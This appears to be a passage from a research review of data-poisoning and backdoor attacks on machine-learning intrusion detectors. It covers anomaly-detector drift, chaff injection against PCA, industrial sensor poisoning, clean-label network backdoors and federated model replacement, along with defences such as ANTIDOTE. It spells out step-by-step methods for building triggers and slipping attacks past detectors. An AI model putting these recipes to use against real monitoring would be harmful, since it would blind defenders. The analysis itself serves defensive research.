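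Flipping all the labels reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the detector's memory would have, since a detector with no memory scored almost exactly the same, at 0.52%. The two classes from the last stage make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test records, or 0.52%, so a model that gets those two classes right and everything else wrong would get this score.

The damage would probably be smaller in a working network, where benign traffic arrives all the time. Ariffin and colleagues make this point about earlier research and ran a second version of their experiment with benign traffic in every stage. A detector without memory still scored 77% in that version, although it did badly on many of the attacks. They did not test either of their poisoning attacks in that version.

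In their other attack, a backdoor, the attacker altered the timing features of some stored records and set their labels to "benign". An intruder could reproduce this trigger in live traffic by pacing the packets. Overall accuracy stayed at 99.92% with the smallest memory and 97.76% with the largest. In six of nine measurements, the backdoor's success rate was between 95% and 100%. The other three rates were between 150% and 220%, which is impossible for a share of flows. Ariffin and colleagues estimated success by comparing the errors of the poisoned and clean detectors, but some of the extra errors had other causes, including triggers left in the test data from an earlier stage. The backdoor clearly worked, but the exact rates are unreliable.

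### Editing the model or the training code

An attacker who can write to the model doesn't need to predict what the victim will learn, because they can choose the parameters θ in the previous section's two-level problem directly. In the small malware detector, they would change the midpoint from 5 to 7. This takes no poisoned samples, so no poison budget applies, and the labeller and data filters have nothing to catch. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, accordingly classifies model poisoning separately from data poisoning, and Høyheim and colleagues exclude it from their threat model.

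An attacker who edits a model loses the edit if the defender trains a new one from scratch on clean data. The edit is more likely to survive if the defender updates the existing model, as in the replay experiment. Poisoned data stays in the data store and affects each new model trained on it until someone removes it.

Malicious training code takes effect each time the defender runs it. It also lets the attacker control details of training, such as how samples are grouped into minibatches, the small sets that neural networks train on. *Poison Frogs!* describes an earlier attack that needed poison to make up at least 12.5% of every minibatch. An attacker who controls the code can guarantee that proportion, which is impossible for one who can only add data.

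### Who can hold this access

An engineer who maintains the detector can often write to the training data, labels and model, while an analyst may only be able to set labels. An intruder has whatever write access the compromised machine and account provide. Organisations often keep training data on a separate, restricted machine, so an intruder may reach the data but not the detector, or the reverse.

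When an outside firm trains the model, the victim gives it access. The firm chooses the data, the labels and the code, and the customer may be unable to inspect the finished product.

Høyheim and colleagues also mention annotators, who label data for other companies. An attacker could bribe an annotator or get a job with the annotation company. Annotators can flip labels but normally can't change the samples. The backdoor described above needs both a trigger and a false label, so a bribed annotator would need a partner to supply samples containing the trigger, or would have to use a pattern that already occurs in the data.

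An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset can control both the samples and the labels without a partner and without entering the victim's network. In the threat model of Høyheim and colleagues, the attacker uploads a dataset to a popular hosting site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, or puts a copy of a well-known dataset on another site that imitates the original. The victim then downloads the dataset and trains on it. Høyheim and colleagues think this is a realistic risk even for military organisations, which may have to use public data because good labelled attack data is scarce.

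The publisher can't choose who downloads the data or find out which model it will train. The victim can reduce the share of poison by mixing in their own records, or remove the false labels by relabeling the data. The publisher also has to act before the download, whereas an employee or intruder could poison either the initial training or, as in a scenario that Yudin and colleagues describe, a later round of retraining.

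### Why not disable the detector?

Apruzzese and colleagues' framework excludes attackers who control the detector, because they could stop the program, delete its alerts or add an exception for their own traffic. This also gives them less reason to use poisoning. Poisoning is slower, because the attacker has to wait for the next round of training, and it may not work.

The objection holds for an intruder who controls the running detector and needs a few hours to steal some files. It also holds for most availability attacks by people with this much access, because a detector whose accuracy has dropped from 99.95% to 0.5% is at least as conspicuous as one that has been switched off.

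Poisoning may be the only way to influence a detector for attackers who can write to its training data but have no access to the running detector. The clearest examples are a dataset publisher and a bribed annotator. An intruder who has reached only the data store and an outside firm that trains the model but doesn't run it are in the same position.

People who could disable the detector may still prefer a backdoor because it is harder to notice. Administrators soon see that a detector has stopped, and any of them can read an exception in its settings. A backdoor is spread across the parameters of a neural network that otherwise performs normally, as in the experiments of Høyheim, Spelter and their colleagues. This matters most to an employee who would be an obvious suspect if the detector failed and to a firm that wants to keep its customers, and less to an intruder who expects to be gone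 before anyone investigates. To keep this advantage, the attacker must also hide the poisoning itself, since access logs may record a change to the data store and an audit may reveal false labels.

Another reason to poison stored data is that the poison can remain after the attacker loses access, whether an intruder is shut out by a password reset or a rebuilt machine, or an employee leaves the company. Ariffin and colleagues argue that corrupting a replay memory once would influence all later training. But in their experiments the attacker corrupted it again after every stage, so they haven't shown how long the effects of a single intrusion would last. If the defender regularly retrains from scratch, an edit to the model alone would last only until the next retraining.

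| Who holds the access | What they can write | Can they disable the detector? | Why they might poison it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who runs the detector | Usually data, labels, code and model | Yes | Concealment; persistence after they leave |
| Intruder who controls the detector | The model, and sometimes the data | Yes | Concealment during a long operation; persistence if they can also write to the data |
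| Intruder in the data store only | Data and labels | No | They have no direct access to the detector; the poison may also outlast the intrusion |
| Outside firm that trains the model | Data, labels, code and model before delivery | Only if it also runs the detector | Usually no access after delivery; concealment from the customer |
| Bribed annotator | Labels of the samples they receive | No | They have no access to the detector |
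| Publisher of a poisoned dataset | Samples and labels in that dataset | No | They have no access to the victim's network |

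## Shifting what an anomaly detector treats as normal

An attacker with a foothold on a monitored network can poison an anomaly detector without altering its stored data or setting any labels. They generate activity that is unusual but still within what the detector accepts. Once retrained on that activity, the detector accepts behavior slightly further from what it previously treated as normal. The attacker repeats this until the detector accepts the intrusion they have planned. BAE Systems' *THUTMOSE* (2016), a study of learned intrusion detectors for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, calls this process adversarial drift.

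Many defenders train only on activity that the current model did not flag. The model in effect labels its own training data, so each poisoned sample has to look normal when it arrives. This limits how far one step of the attack can move the model. The effort the attack takes depends on the size of that step, the distance to the planned intrusion, and how much legitimate activity the detector learns from in the meantime.

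### A detector built on a running mean

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how much effort it takes to poison a very simple detector. The detector represents each event as a point and flags any new point farther than a fixed distance *r* from the mean of the points it has accepted. It updates the mean after every accepted point. The attacker can add points but can't alter existing ones.

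Suppose the detector's memory always holds the equivalent of *n* points. A new point *x* moves the mean from *c* to

*c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

The detector would flag *x* if it were more than *r* away from *c*, so an accepted point moves the mean by at most *r*/*n*. The attacker's best choice is a point exactly *r* away, in the direction of the planned intrusion. The next point does the same from the new mean. A total shift of *d* therefore takes

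*nd*/*r* points.

If the detector never forgets anything, the cost is the exponential one that Barreno and colleagues found in 2006. After *i* attack points the mean rests on *n* + *i* points, so the next one moves it by only about *r*/(*n* + *i*). These shrinking steps add up to about *r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*), and a shift of *d* takes at least

*n* × (e^(*d*/*r*) − 1) points.

With *n* = 1,000, *r* = 1 and *d* = 5, the attacker needs 5,000 points against the detector with fixed memory and about 147,400 against the one with unlimited memory. But a detector with unlimited memory also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data, which defeats the purpose of retraining it.

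If the detector's memory is fixed, the number of points the attacker needs depends on which stored point the detector deletes to make room for each new one. The formula is exact if each new point replaces a copy of the current mean, and it holds on average if the detector deletes a stored point at random. Deleting the oldest point helps the attacker more, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent. The deleted point usually lies on the far side of the mean from the new one, so in the long run the mean moves about twice as fast and the attacker needs roughly half as many points.

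An attacker with pipeline access could cause the same shift with one point. Nothing checks the distance of a point written directly into the stored data, so a single record 5,005 radii from the mean of 1,000 others moves that mean by 5 radii. This works only if the features can take such extreme values. Kloft and Laskov's experiments scaled every point to the same length, which keeps any two points within 2 units of each other. With that scaling, the attacker would have to write many points or edit the stored mean.

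A shift of 5 radii would also be hard to hide. Once the mean has moved by more than 2 radii, the accepted region no longer overlaps the original one, so the detector flags everything it used to treat as normal.

### How honest traffic limits the shift

So far, the attacker has supplied everything that the detector learns from. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a fraction *v* of the accepted points, while the rest come from honest users whose activity still averages out at the original mean. When the mean has shifted by *d*, an attack point pushes it forward by *r*/*n* and an honest point pulls it back by *d*/*n* on average. The two effects cancel when *vr* = (1 − *v*)*d*, so the mean settles near

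*d* = *rv*/(1 − *v*)

Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack continues. Individual runs vary around the expected shift, but they vary less when the memory is large.

| Attacker's share of accepted traffic | Limit of the average shift, in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 15% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 83.3% | 5 |

An attacker who supplies less than five sixths of the accepted traffic therefore cannot, on average, achieve the 5-radius shift in the earlier example. If the attacker has a 10% share and the detector has a memory of 1,000 points, the mean covers 95% of the distance to the attacker's limit after only about 3,300 points, of which the attacker has sent about 330. Continuing the attack then moves the mean almost no further.

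The proof assumes that honest points are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution and all lie within *r* of the original mean. It also assumes that the attacker knows the current mean precisely and can place points exactly. A real attacker would usually have less knowledge and control, and so do worse.

The proof favours the defender by assuming that the detector accepts every honest point, no matter how far the mean has moved. In reality, as the mean moves, honest points on the far side start to fall outside the accepted region. The detector stops learning from them, which raises the attacker's share of the accepted traffic and lets the mean move further. Kloft and Laskov address this in a second analysis, where the defender measures the false alarm rate and, if it exceeds a cap, restores a safe model and suspends learning. With a cap of 0.5% and an attacker who sends 10% of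 the traffic, the limit on the mean's movement rises only from 0.111 to 0.117 radii.

The result also depends on which traffic the detector pools together. An infected laptop might produce a tiny share of a company's traffic, but if the detector keeps a separate model for each machine, the attacker could supply almost all the data for the laptop's model, and the limit would offer little protection. Similarly, if the detector's memory covers only an hour, an attacker can supply a large share of the data by sending most of their traffic during a quiet hour.

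### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested these predictions on 2,950 real requests to a web server and 20 types of attack on web software. Their detector described each request by the three-character sequences it contained. The attacks lay only slightly outside the accepted region, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond its edge. According to the formula, an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get one of them accepted. A simulation of an attack at the upper end of this range closely matched the formula, with the poisoning failing when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeding at 16%.

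At these short distances, unlimited memory hardly helps the defender. To achieve a shift of 0.179 radii, an attacker needs 179 points against a fixed memory of 1,000 points and about 196 against an unlimited one. The exponential growth in the number of points needed becomes important only for intrusions that look very different from normal traffic.

In another test, the attacker supplied all the new traffic to a detector with a memory of 250 requests. For every type of attack, the attacker needed fewer than 90 requests to succeed, even though the detector deleted the stored request most similar to each new one, which might be expected to preserve older data. The mean moved about half as fast as the formula for a fixed memory predicts, partly because the attacker had to build requests that only approximated the ideal points. Kloft and Laskov built them by joining pieces of genuine requests,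 which can make them conspicuously long.

Anyone can send requests to a public web server, so an attacker can insert the poison without first gaining access to the network. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker also intercepts traffic on its way to the server to track the mean. Tracking the mean does require network access, or at least a good substitute for the server's normal traffic.

Whether 15% is realistic depends on how much traffic the site gets. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating that share would take a lot of resources on a busy site. On a server that receives a few hundred requests a day, an attacker would need to send only a few dozen.

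### Detectors based on principal components

A network operator can also look for anomalies in the volume of traffic across a whole network. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector of this type that Lakhina and colleagues had published in 2004. Its job is to notice denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a victim with traffic. The detector works as follows:

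1. It records the volume of traffic on every link at regular intervals.
2. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which the volumes vary most. In the test network, four of these directions captured most of the variation.
3. It splits each new set of measurements into a part that lies along those directions, which it treats as normal, and a remainder.
4. It raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

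This detector treats large variation as normal if the training data varied in the same way. An attacker planning a flood can therefore first send irregular amounts of junk traffic, known as chaff, along the route the flood will take. After retraining, one of the normal directions points partly along that route, so a flood there leaves a smaller remainder.

In an example network with two independent traffic flows, flow A has a variance of 9 and flow B has a variance of 1. The detector keeps only the direction with the most variance, which is A's, so a flood that adds 14 units to B falls entirely into the remainder and sets off an alarm. If the attacker adds 14 units of chaff to B in a random tenth of the training intervals, an average of only 1.4 units per interval, B's variance rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 14², or 17.6, to 18.6. The retrained detector keeps B's direction instead, and a flood on B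 leaves no remainder. In a real network the attacker doesn't need to replace a direction completely, since even a partial rotation makes the remainder smaller.

### What the attacker knows about the traffic

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes the attacker's access in more detail. The attacker has compromised a router at the point where the flood will enter the network, or controls customers' machines that connect there. They can add traffic but can't delay or delete anyone else's. They also don't falsify the traffic reports that routers send to the detector, because reports from neighbouring routers could reveal the deception. Since the detector measures only traffic volumes, the attacker can easily turn a desired change in the features into real traffic.

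Rubinstein and colleagues compare attackers with three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker sees the current volume on the link where they inject chaff. They add chaff only when that volume is already high, and add more the higher it is. A globally informed attacker knows the volume on every link, including future volumes, and can add chaff anywhere. The researchers considered this attacker unrealistic and included it to find out how bad the attack could get.

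Local knowledge helps because an attacker who knows when traffic peaks can send chaff at those times, which can produce more variation for the same volume. The variance of the combined traffic equals the variance of the original traffic, plus the variance of the chaff, plus twice the covariance between them. That covariance is zero on average if the attacker sends chaff at random times, but positive if the attacker sends it at the peaks.

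The 2008 experiments used traffic from Abilene, a research network that linked 12 sites across the United States. Each week of data contained 2,016 measurements, one every five minutes. The attacker sent chaff for a week, the detector retrained on that week's data, and the attacker launched the flood the week after. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. A locally informed attacker doubled this rate by adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the route. Adding 10% raised the rate to 24%. Random chaff was less effective.

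At 24%, the detector still catches about three quarters of the floods, so an attacker can't count on any particular flood succeeding. The 2009 paper reports more serious damage to the detector's overall performance. With moderate amounts of chaff, it began to approach random guessing once false alarms were also counted.

These results are evidence against Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that poisoning from a foothold is unfeasible without read access to the training data. In the 2009 paper, all three kinds of attacker easily compromised the original detector, including the kind that knew nothing about the traffic. But all three knew the network operator was using a PCA detector.

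### Poisoning over several weeks

A sudden burst of chaff may set off an alarm, and if the defender removes flagged intervals before retraining, that chaff never reaches the next model. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore also tested a gradual attack called Boiling Frog. The attacker starts with very little chaff, most of which the detector accepts and includes when it retrains at the end of the week. The new model treats slightly more variation along the chosen route as normal, so the attacker can send more chaff the next week without triggering alarms.

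In the 2008 experiments, an attacker who increased the volume by 5% each week had a 50% chance of getting a flood past the detector after three weeks. According to the 2009 paper, gradual poisoning can reach the same miss rate as the one-week attacks while using far less chaff, but it takes longer.

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared four poisoning schedules, with weekly growth of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster schedules raised the miss rate substantially within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. The attacker has to keep the foothold throughout, so a slower schedule leaves more time to lose it for unrelated reasons, such as a routine software update. It also leaves more time for a legitimate change in traffic to undo some of the earlier poisoning.

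### A robust version of the detector

Variance squares every deviation, so a few extreme values can outweigh all the others and inflate it. ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed in 2009, looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the data from their own median. If a minority of the values are already extreme, making them more extreme does not change it.

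In the two-flow example, if both flows follow a normal distribution, the median absolute deviation is about 2.0 for flow A and about 0.67 for flow B. The chaff that raised B's variance from 1 to 18.6 raises its median absolute deviation only to about 0.77. The robust detector's direction therefore stays close to A's, so it still catches a flood on B.

Rubinstein and colleagues also had to change the alarm threshold. The original formula assumed that prediction errors follow a normal distribution, but large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Nelson showed that with the robust directions, the old threshold would have flagged too much legitimate traffic. ANTIDOTE uses a threshold based on the Laplace distribution, which allows for more large errors.

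Without poisoning, the two detectors performed about equally well in Nelson's tests. When the attacker added 10% chaff, the original detector became much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE lost only a little accuracy. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all routes through the network, but Nelson found one weak spot, the connection through Washington, where both detectors were moderately vulnerable to evasion.

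The defence relies on poisoned intervals being a minority, so an attacker who added varying amounts of chaff in most intervals could, in principle, still shift the median. The published tests covered only one network and a limited set of chaff strategies, and none of the attacks described here was designed specifically against the robust detector.

### False readings from an industrial sensor

In an industrial plant, an attacker may start with access to only a single sensor. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studies plants in which sensors send readings to a controller, a small computer that operates pumps and valves. A detector elsewhere in the plant receives the same readings and checks whether they match normal operation.

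The attacker can replace or reprogram the sensor, interfere with it from outside, or send false data over its connection to the controller. They can't reach the protected network between the controller and the detector, so the controller and detector receive the same false reading. Kravchik and colleagues consider this more realistic than earlier work in which the attacker could send different values to each. This setup might describe a plant with sensors spread over a large area and a well-guarded control room. However, the researchers assume the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters and retraining schedule, reasoning that states often sponsor attacks on such plants.

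The attacker wants to report a false value later without raising an alarm. For example, they might report that a full water tank is almost empty, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent signals and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar patterns well, and it raises an alarm if the reconstruction error stays above a threshold throughout a short period.

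The defender retrains the detector on recent readings that caused no alarm. The poison therefore has to pass the detector, and the retrained detector must not start raising false alarms on normal readings. In the simpler of their two methods, Kravchik and colleagues prepared the poison like this:

1. The attacker starts with a normal signal and the false signal they eventually want to send.
2. They calculate a signal partway between the two.
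3. They test it on a copy of the detector. If it causes an alarm, they try a smaller step.
4. If it passes, they add it to the poison, retrain the copy and continue from there.
5. They stop when the copy accepts the final false signal, or when the steps become too small to be useful.

The other method, back-gradient optimisation, works backwards through the detector's training to estimate how changing the poison would change the trained model. It then adjusts the poison in the direction that most helps the attacker.

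Kravchik and colleagues tested both on data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for research. They chose seven attacks that falsify the water level in a tank, and varied how many consecutive readings the detector processed together. Each attempt could use up to 300 iterations. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and the range in the number of poison samples they needed.

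| Readings processed together | Stepwise method | Samples | Back-gradient method | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

Each sample here is a stretch of signal rather than a single reading, so even one can represent a considerable period of false data. In a separate test on artificial signals, ten samples were as long as the entire original training set, and many attacks needed several times that amount. Kravchik and colleagues concluded that the detectors are naturally somewhat robust, because the plant may change or an operator may notice before the attacker finishes.

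Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning much harder. At the usual threshold, the two attacks that change the water level gradually needed only one or two samples. Kravchik and colleagues therefore tested those two, along with one abrupt attack, at half that threshold, and all but one of the failures came from these stricter tests. They found that the defender could have lowered the threshold to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms on the SWaT data. Processing more readings together also made poisoning harder and reduced accuracy only slightly. In one comparison on the artificial signals, the largest attack needed 8 samples against a detector that processed 2 readings, 5 against one that processed 22, and 62 when either detector could raise the alarm.

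The detector's design can also put a hard limit on the shift. Normal data for this autoencoder lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and its last layer can only output values between −1 and 1. Poisoning therefore cannot teach it to reconstruct a signal far outside its output range. The running mean has no such limit unless its features are bounded.

The experiments simulated the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation, so they did not capture how the plant would react to the poisoning. The controller acts on the same false readings that poison the detector, so the attacker would disturb the plant during the poisoning as well as during the final attack. Pumps would respond, other sensors would register the change, and the recorded signals would no longer match the ones the attacker had prepared. Calculating the poison was also too slow to do in real time, as each iteration took roughly 30 to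 80 seconds on artificial signals.

### Contaminated records from the same plant

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used the SWaT data to test a wider range of detectors in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They contaminated the training data of 11 detectors, including PCA, an autoencoder and several methods that compare each new record with similar stored ones. They trained each detector offline on an archive of supposedly normal operation.

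This attacker needs pipeline access instead, because they alter the archive, for example by compromising the server that stores the plant's history. The same contamination could happen by accident if someone exports the wrong time period and includes an attack in the normal data. Either way, the poison does not have to pass the existing detector first, although it did in the earlier attacks.

Ozbek and colleagues tried adding randomly chosen attack records, adding the attack records closest to the average normal record, and adding random noise to normal records. The number of contaminated records ranged from 1% to 10% of the size of the clean training set, which for most of the detectors meant up to about 27,700 records. Adding attack records did the most damage, particularly to detectors that rely on distances between records or on how densely the records cluster. PCA and three other methods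 stayed relatively stable, and the neural networks fell in between. Noise had comparatively little effect, although they tested only one noise level. A detector's accuracy on clean data didn't predict how well it would withstand contamination.

Distance-based detectors are vulnerable because they can score a new record using only a few neighbours. If a detector measures the distance to the fifth-nearest stored record, five copies of an attack are enough to make that attack look normal, however many records are stored. The same copies would barely change a running mean. Poisoning is harder if the attacker must get the copies past the existing detector, which would flag them as long as they had no close neighbours.

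The result may exaggerate this weakness. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by individual record rather than by time, so some of the added attack records were probably recorded within seconds of test records and nearly identical to them. A real attacker who wanted to hide a future attack would have to predict its readings that closely.

PCA was stable here but not in the Abilene experiments, perhaps because the attacks were different. Rubinstein and colleagues designed their chaff to add variance in the direction of a planned flood, while Ozbek and colleagues added existing attack records without optimising them against any detector. Ozbek and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds using clean, labelled data, which an operator with a compromised archive may not have.

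## Compromised hosts and devices that feed a traffic classifier

An anomaly detector can learn to accept an attacker's traffic without labels, but a supervised traffic classifier needs them. An attacker who controls one host on the network usually can't choose the labels. The attacker can add connections to that host's traffic but can't remove other hosts' connections.

An attacker who controls a host can keep it doing its ordinary work while also making a few unusual but harmless connections. The labeller then has good reason to label the host's traffic benign. The classifier may then learn to associate those connections with benign traffic, and a later attack that includes them may get through. This works only while nobody knows that the host is compromised. If the labeller finds out and labels all of the host's traffic malicious, the classifier will learn to associate the same connections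 with malicious traffic.

### Building a trigger from real connections

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) tested a clean-label backdoor of this kind, which extends a 2021 attack on malware classifiers that the next section covers. Traffic is harder to work with than files because each training sample summarises many connections, and one extra connection changes several features at once. The classifier reads logs from Zeek, a network monitoring tool, and each sample describes what one internal machine did on one destination port during a 30-second window. The features include the number of connections of each type, the bytes and packets sent, and the number of outside addresses contacted.

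The attacker knows which features the classifier uses and has a small labelled sample of similar traffic. They may also be able to query the classifier. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker ranks the features by their influence on the classifier's decisions and keeps the top eight. One way to rank them is SHAP, a method that estimates each feature's influence by querying the classifier many times. Another is to train a decision tree on the attacker's own sample and see which features it relies on, which takes no queries.
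2. They choose a target value for each feature, set at the 95th percentile among malicious samples. The attacker can only add traffic, so the target has to be high. If 95% of malicious samples contain 12 connections or fewer, for example, the attacker can bring almost any malicious sample up to 12.
3. They search their malicious samples for the one closest to all eight targets. Since this sample came from real traffic, its combination of values must be possible.
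4. They extract an unbroken run of connections from that sample's log that produces the same values. This run is the trigger.
5. The compromised host makes these connections alongside its ordinary traffic. The resulting samples keep their benign labels, and the attacker waits for the defender to train on them.
6. During a real attack, the attacker's malware makes the same connections in the same window as its malicious ones.

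The trigger's values normally indicate malicious traffic, so the classifier has to learn that this combination is an exception in order to fit the poisoned samples.

Step 5 is uncertain because the experiments relied on the assumption that a sample would keep its benign label after the attacker added the trigger. The trigger comes from recorded malware traffic, so a labeller who checks individual connections against a list of known malicious servers might label the sample malicious.

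### Success rates and poison budgets

Severi and colleagues attacked a neural network and gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. Their main dataset contains about nine million connections from a university network, including traffic from the Neris botnet. Before poisoning, the neural network detected 88.7% of malicious samples and the trees detected 92.5%.

With 0.1% of the training samples poisoned, up to 70% of malicious samples containing the trigger got past the trees. With 1% poisoned, the rate reached 95%. These rates count only samples that a clean model had classified correctly. Performance on ordinary traffic hardly changed, with an average difference of less than 0.037 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

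On average, ranking features with a decision tree worked at least as well as ranking them with SHAP, so the attacker doesn't need to query the classifier. This makes the attack more realistic from a foothold, since Apruzzese and colleagues considered it difficult and risky to query a network detector. Choosing features at random sometimes worked, but much less reliably.

The attack also worked on a second botnet dataset and on two tasks where the attacker wanted video traffic to be classified as file transfers or chat. In the smallest of these datasets, 0.1% of the training set was a single sample, so its percentages are hard to compare with those from a large network.

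The budget counts samples rather than connections, and each poisoned sample can contain many added connections. Whether one host can meet the budget depends on the size of the network. If 100 hosts produce equal numbers of samples, one compromised host supplies 1% of them. The attacker would have to put the trigger in a tenth of that host's samples to reach 0.1%, and in all of them to reach 1%. In a network of 10,000 hosts, the attacker would need ten compromised hosts to reach even 0.1%.

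### Making the trigger less conspicuous

Severi and colleagues tried two ways of hiding the trigger. The "reduced" trigger leaves out connections that aren't needed to produce the chosen feature values. The "generated" trigger keeps the values of the important features but fills in everything else, such as byte counts, from a statistical model of the attacker's traffic sample. This makes the added connections resemble the surrounding traffic.

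Against the trees, all three versions of the trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time once the budget reached 0.5%. Against the neural network, the full trigger succeeded about 70% of the time, the reduced one about 40%, and the generated one over 70%. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, point out that the generated trigger also fools a neural network that nobody has poisoned. Much of its success may therefore have been evasion, so the result is weak evidence that an attacker can hide the trigger without making the poisoning less effective.

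The evidence that the poison is hard to notice is mixed. A standard anomaly detector trained on clean data scored between 0.045 and 0.099 at picking out the poisoned samples, where a perfect detector would score 1. If 1% of the samples were poisoned, guessing would score about 0.01, so the detector beat guessing but was still far too weak to be useful. The generated trigger was not consistently harder to find than the full one. In another test, the poisoned training set differed less from the clean training set than the clean training set did from the clean test set. That comparison averages over the whole training set, so it could easily miss a few strange samples.

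Generated connections may also break the rules of TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, in which case no real host could produce them. Severi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could check the connections against a formal model of TCP and discard the invalid ones.

The attack was much weaker when the classifier learned its own features. In this version, an autoencoder compressed blocks of 100 connections into features for the neural network, and the trigger took up half of each poisoned block.

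| Share of training samples poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 6.6% |
| 2% | 16.6% |
| 4% | 36.2% |
| 5% | 40.6% |
| 10% | 63.4% |

Few attackers with one host could supply 10% of a network's training data. The small amounts of poisoned data used in the main experiment are therefore enough only if the defender uses features that the attacker can identify and predict.

### Federated intrusion detection

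So far, all the network's traffic has gone into one training set. Privacy rules or limited bandwidth can make this impractical when the traffic comes from many sites. Federated learning lets the sites keep their traffic and share only their models. A central server averages these models, or the changes to them, into a global model and sends it back to the sites for another round of training.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) attacked an intrusion detection system designed for smart homes. Each home has a security gateway that serves as its Wi-Fi router, monitors its devices and trains an anomaly detector for each type of device. In most earlier attacks on federated learning, the attacker controlled the participants, which in this system would be the gateways. Here the attacker controls only devices, such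 as cameras and weather stations, which are often badly secured.

A compromised device mixes small amounts of malware traffic into its normal traffic. If the gateway raises no alarm, it trains on both. On average, malicious traffic could reach about 37% of the volume of benign traffic before the detector flagged it.

The main test simulated 100 gateways and used traffic from one type of weather station. When 20 gateways had a compromised device and the malicious traffic was 35% of the benign volume, the global model accepted all the malware traffic and still classified all normal traffic correctly. The attack was less reliable when 5% or fewer of the gateways were affected, so one infected device in one home would probably not be enough. An attacker would need to compromise the same type of device in many homes, which a botnet could do. Nguyen and colleagues also assumed the attacker had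 full knowledge of the detection system.

More poison did not always help the attacker. When 25 gateways were affected, a defence that grouped similar models and discarded the smaller group removed the poisoned models at a poison rate of 30% but missed them at 20%. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) found that one version of its defence did slightly worse when compromised participants had a low proportion of anomalous data.

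### A compromised device and a compromised gateway

An attacker who controls a device behind an uncompromised gateway can only add traffic. The gateway still checks for anomalies, trains normally and reports its actual results. An attacker who controls the gateway can skip the checks, relabel the data, change the training or send the server a fabricated model instead of a trained one.

The original paper on the smart-home system, *DÏoT* (2018), assumed that gateways are honest. It acknowledged that a malicious user could tamper with the gateway in their own home, which would then no longer enforce any local filtering of poisoned data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a system for water plants that has a similar gap. The system checks each plant's training data before accepting the plant's contribution, but a dishonest plant could submit clean data for the check and train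 on different data.

Some studies assume an attacker whose level of access is between these two. In *WeiDetect* (2025), the attacker can alter the stored traffic data of compromised participants but can't interfere with their training or change the finished models. An infected camera gives an attacker less power than this because it can't rewrite traffic the gateway has already recorded.

### How averaging limits or magnifies one participant

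The smart-home system uses FedAvg, a common averaging rule that gives more weight to participants with more data. If participant *i* has *n*ᵢ samples and sends the model *W*ᵢ, the global model is

*G* = (*n*₁*W*₁ + *n*₂*W*₂ + … ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … )

Suppose ten gateways have 1,000 samples each, and the model is just a threshold score above which traffic triggers an alarm. In every round, nine of the gateways compute a threshold of 5 from clean traffic. The attacker wants to get traffic that scores 7 past the detector.

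First, suppose the attacker controls a device behind the tenth gateway and adds enough traffic to move that gateway's local threshold to 8. The global threshold becomes (9 × 5 + 8)/10, or 5.3. The next round gives the same result, because the local thresholds of the other nine gateways return to 5 each time. The attacker would need to poison seven of the ten gateways to raise the global threshold above 7.

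An attacker who controls the gateway itself can report a threshold of 35. The average is then (9 × 5 + 35)/10, or 8, and the attack gets through after one round. This technique, called model replacement, multiplies the attacker's change by the number of participants to cancel the effect of averaging.

The gateway could also lie about how much data it has. If it reports a threshold of 8 and claims 81,000 samples, it gets 90% of the total weight and the global threshold rises to 7.7. A device behind an honest gateway could exploit the same rule by generating more traffic. If it raised the gateway's true sample count to 9,000, the global threshold would reach 6.5, though a sudden flood of traffic might set off an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this because they gave each gateway about the same amount of data.

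Attackers can exploit other reported numbers in the same way. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) studies drones that detect fake GPS signals. The server gives more weight to drones that report high accuracy, so a compromised drone can gain influence by overstating its accuracy. A defence that examines only the models can't directly detect the false report.

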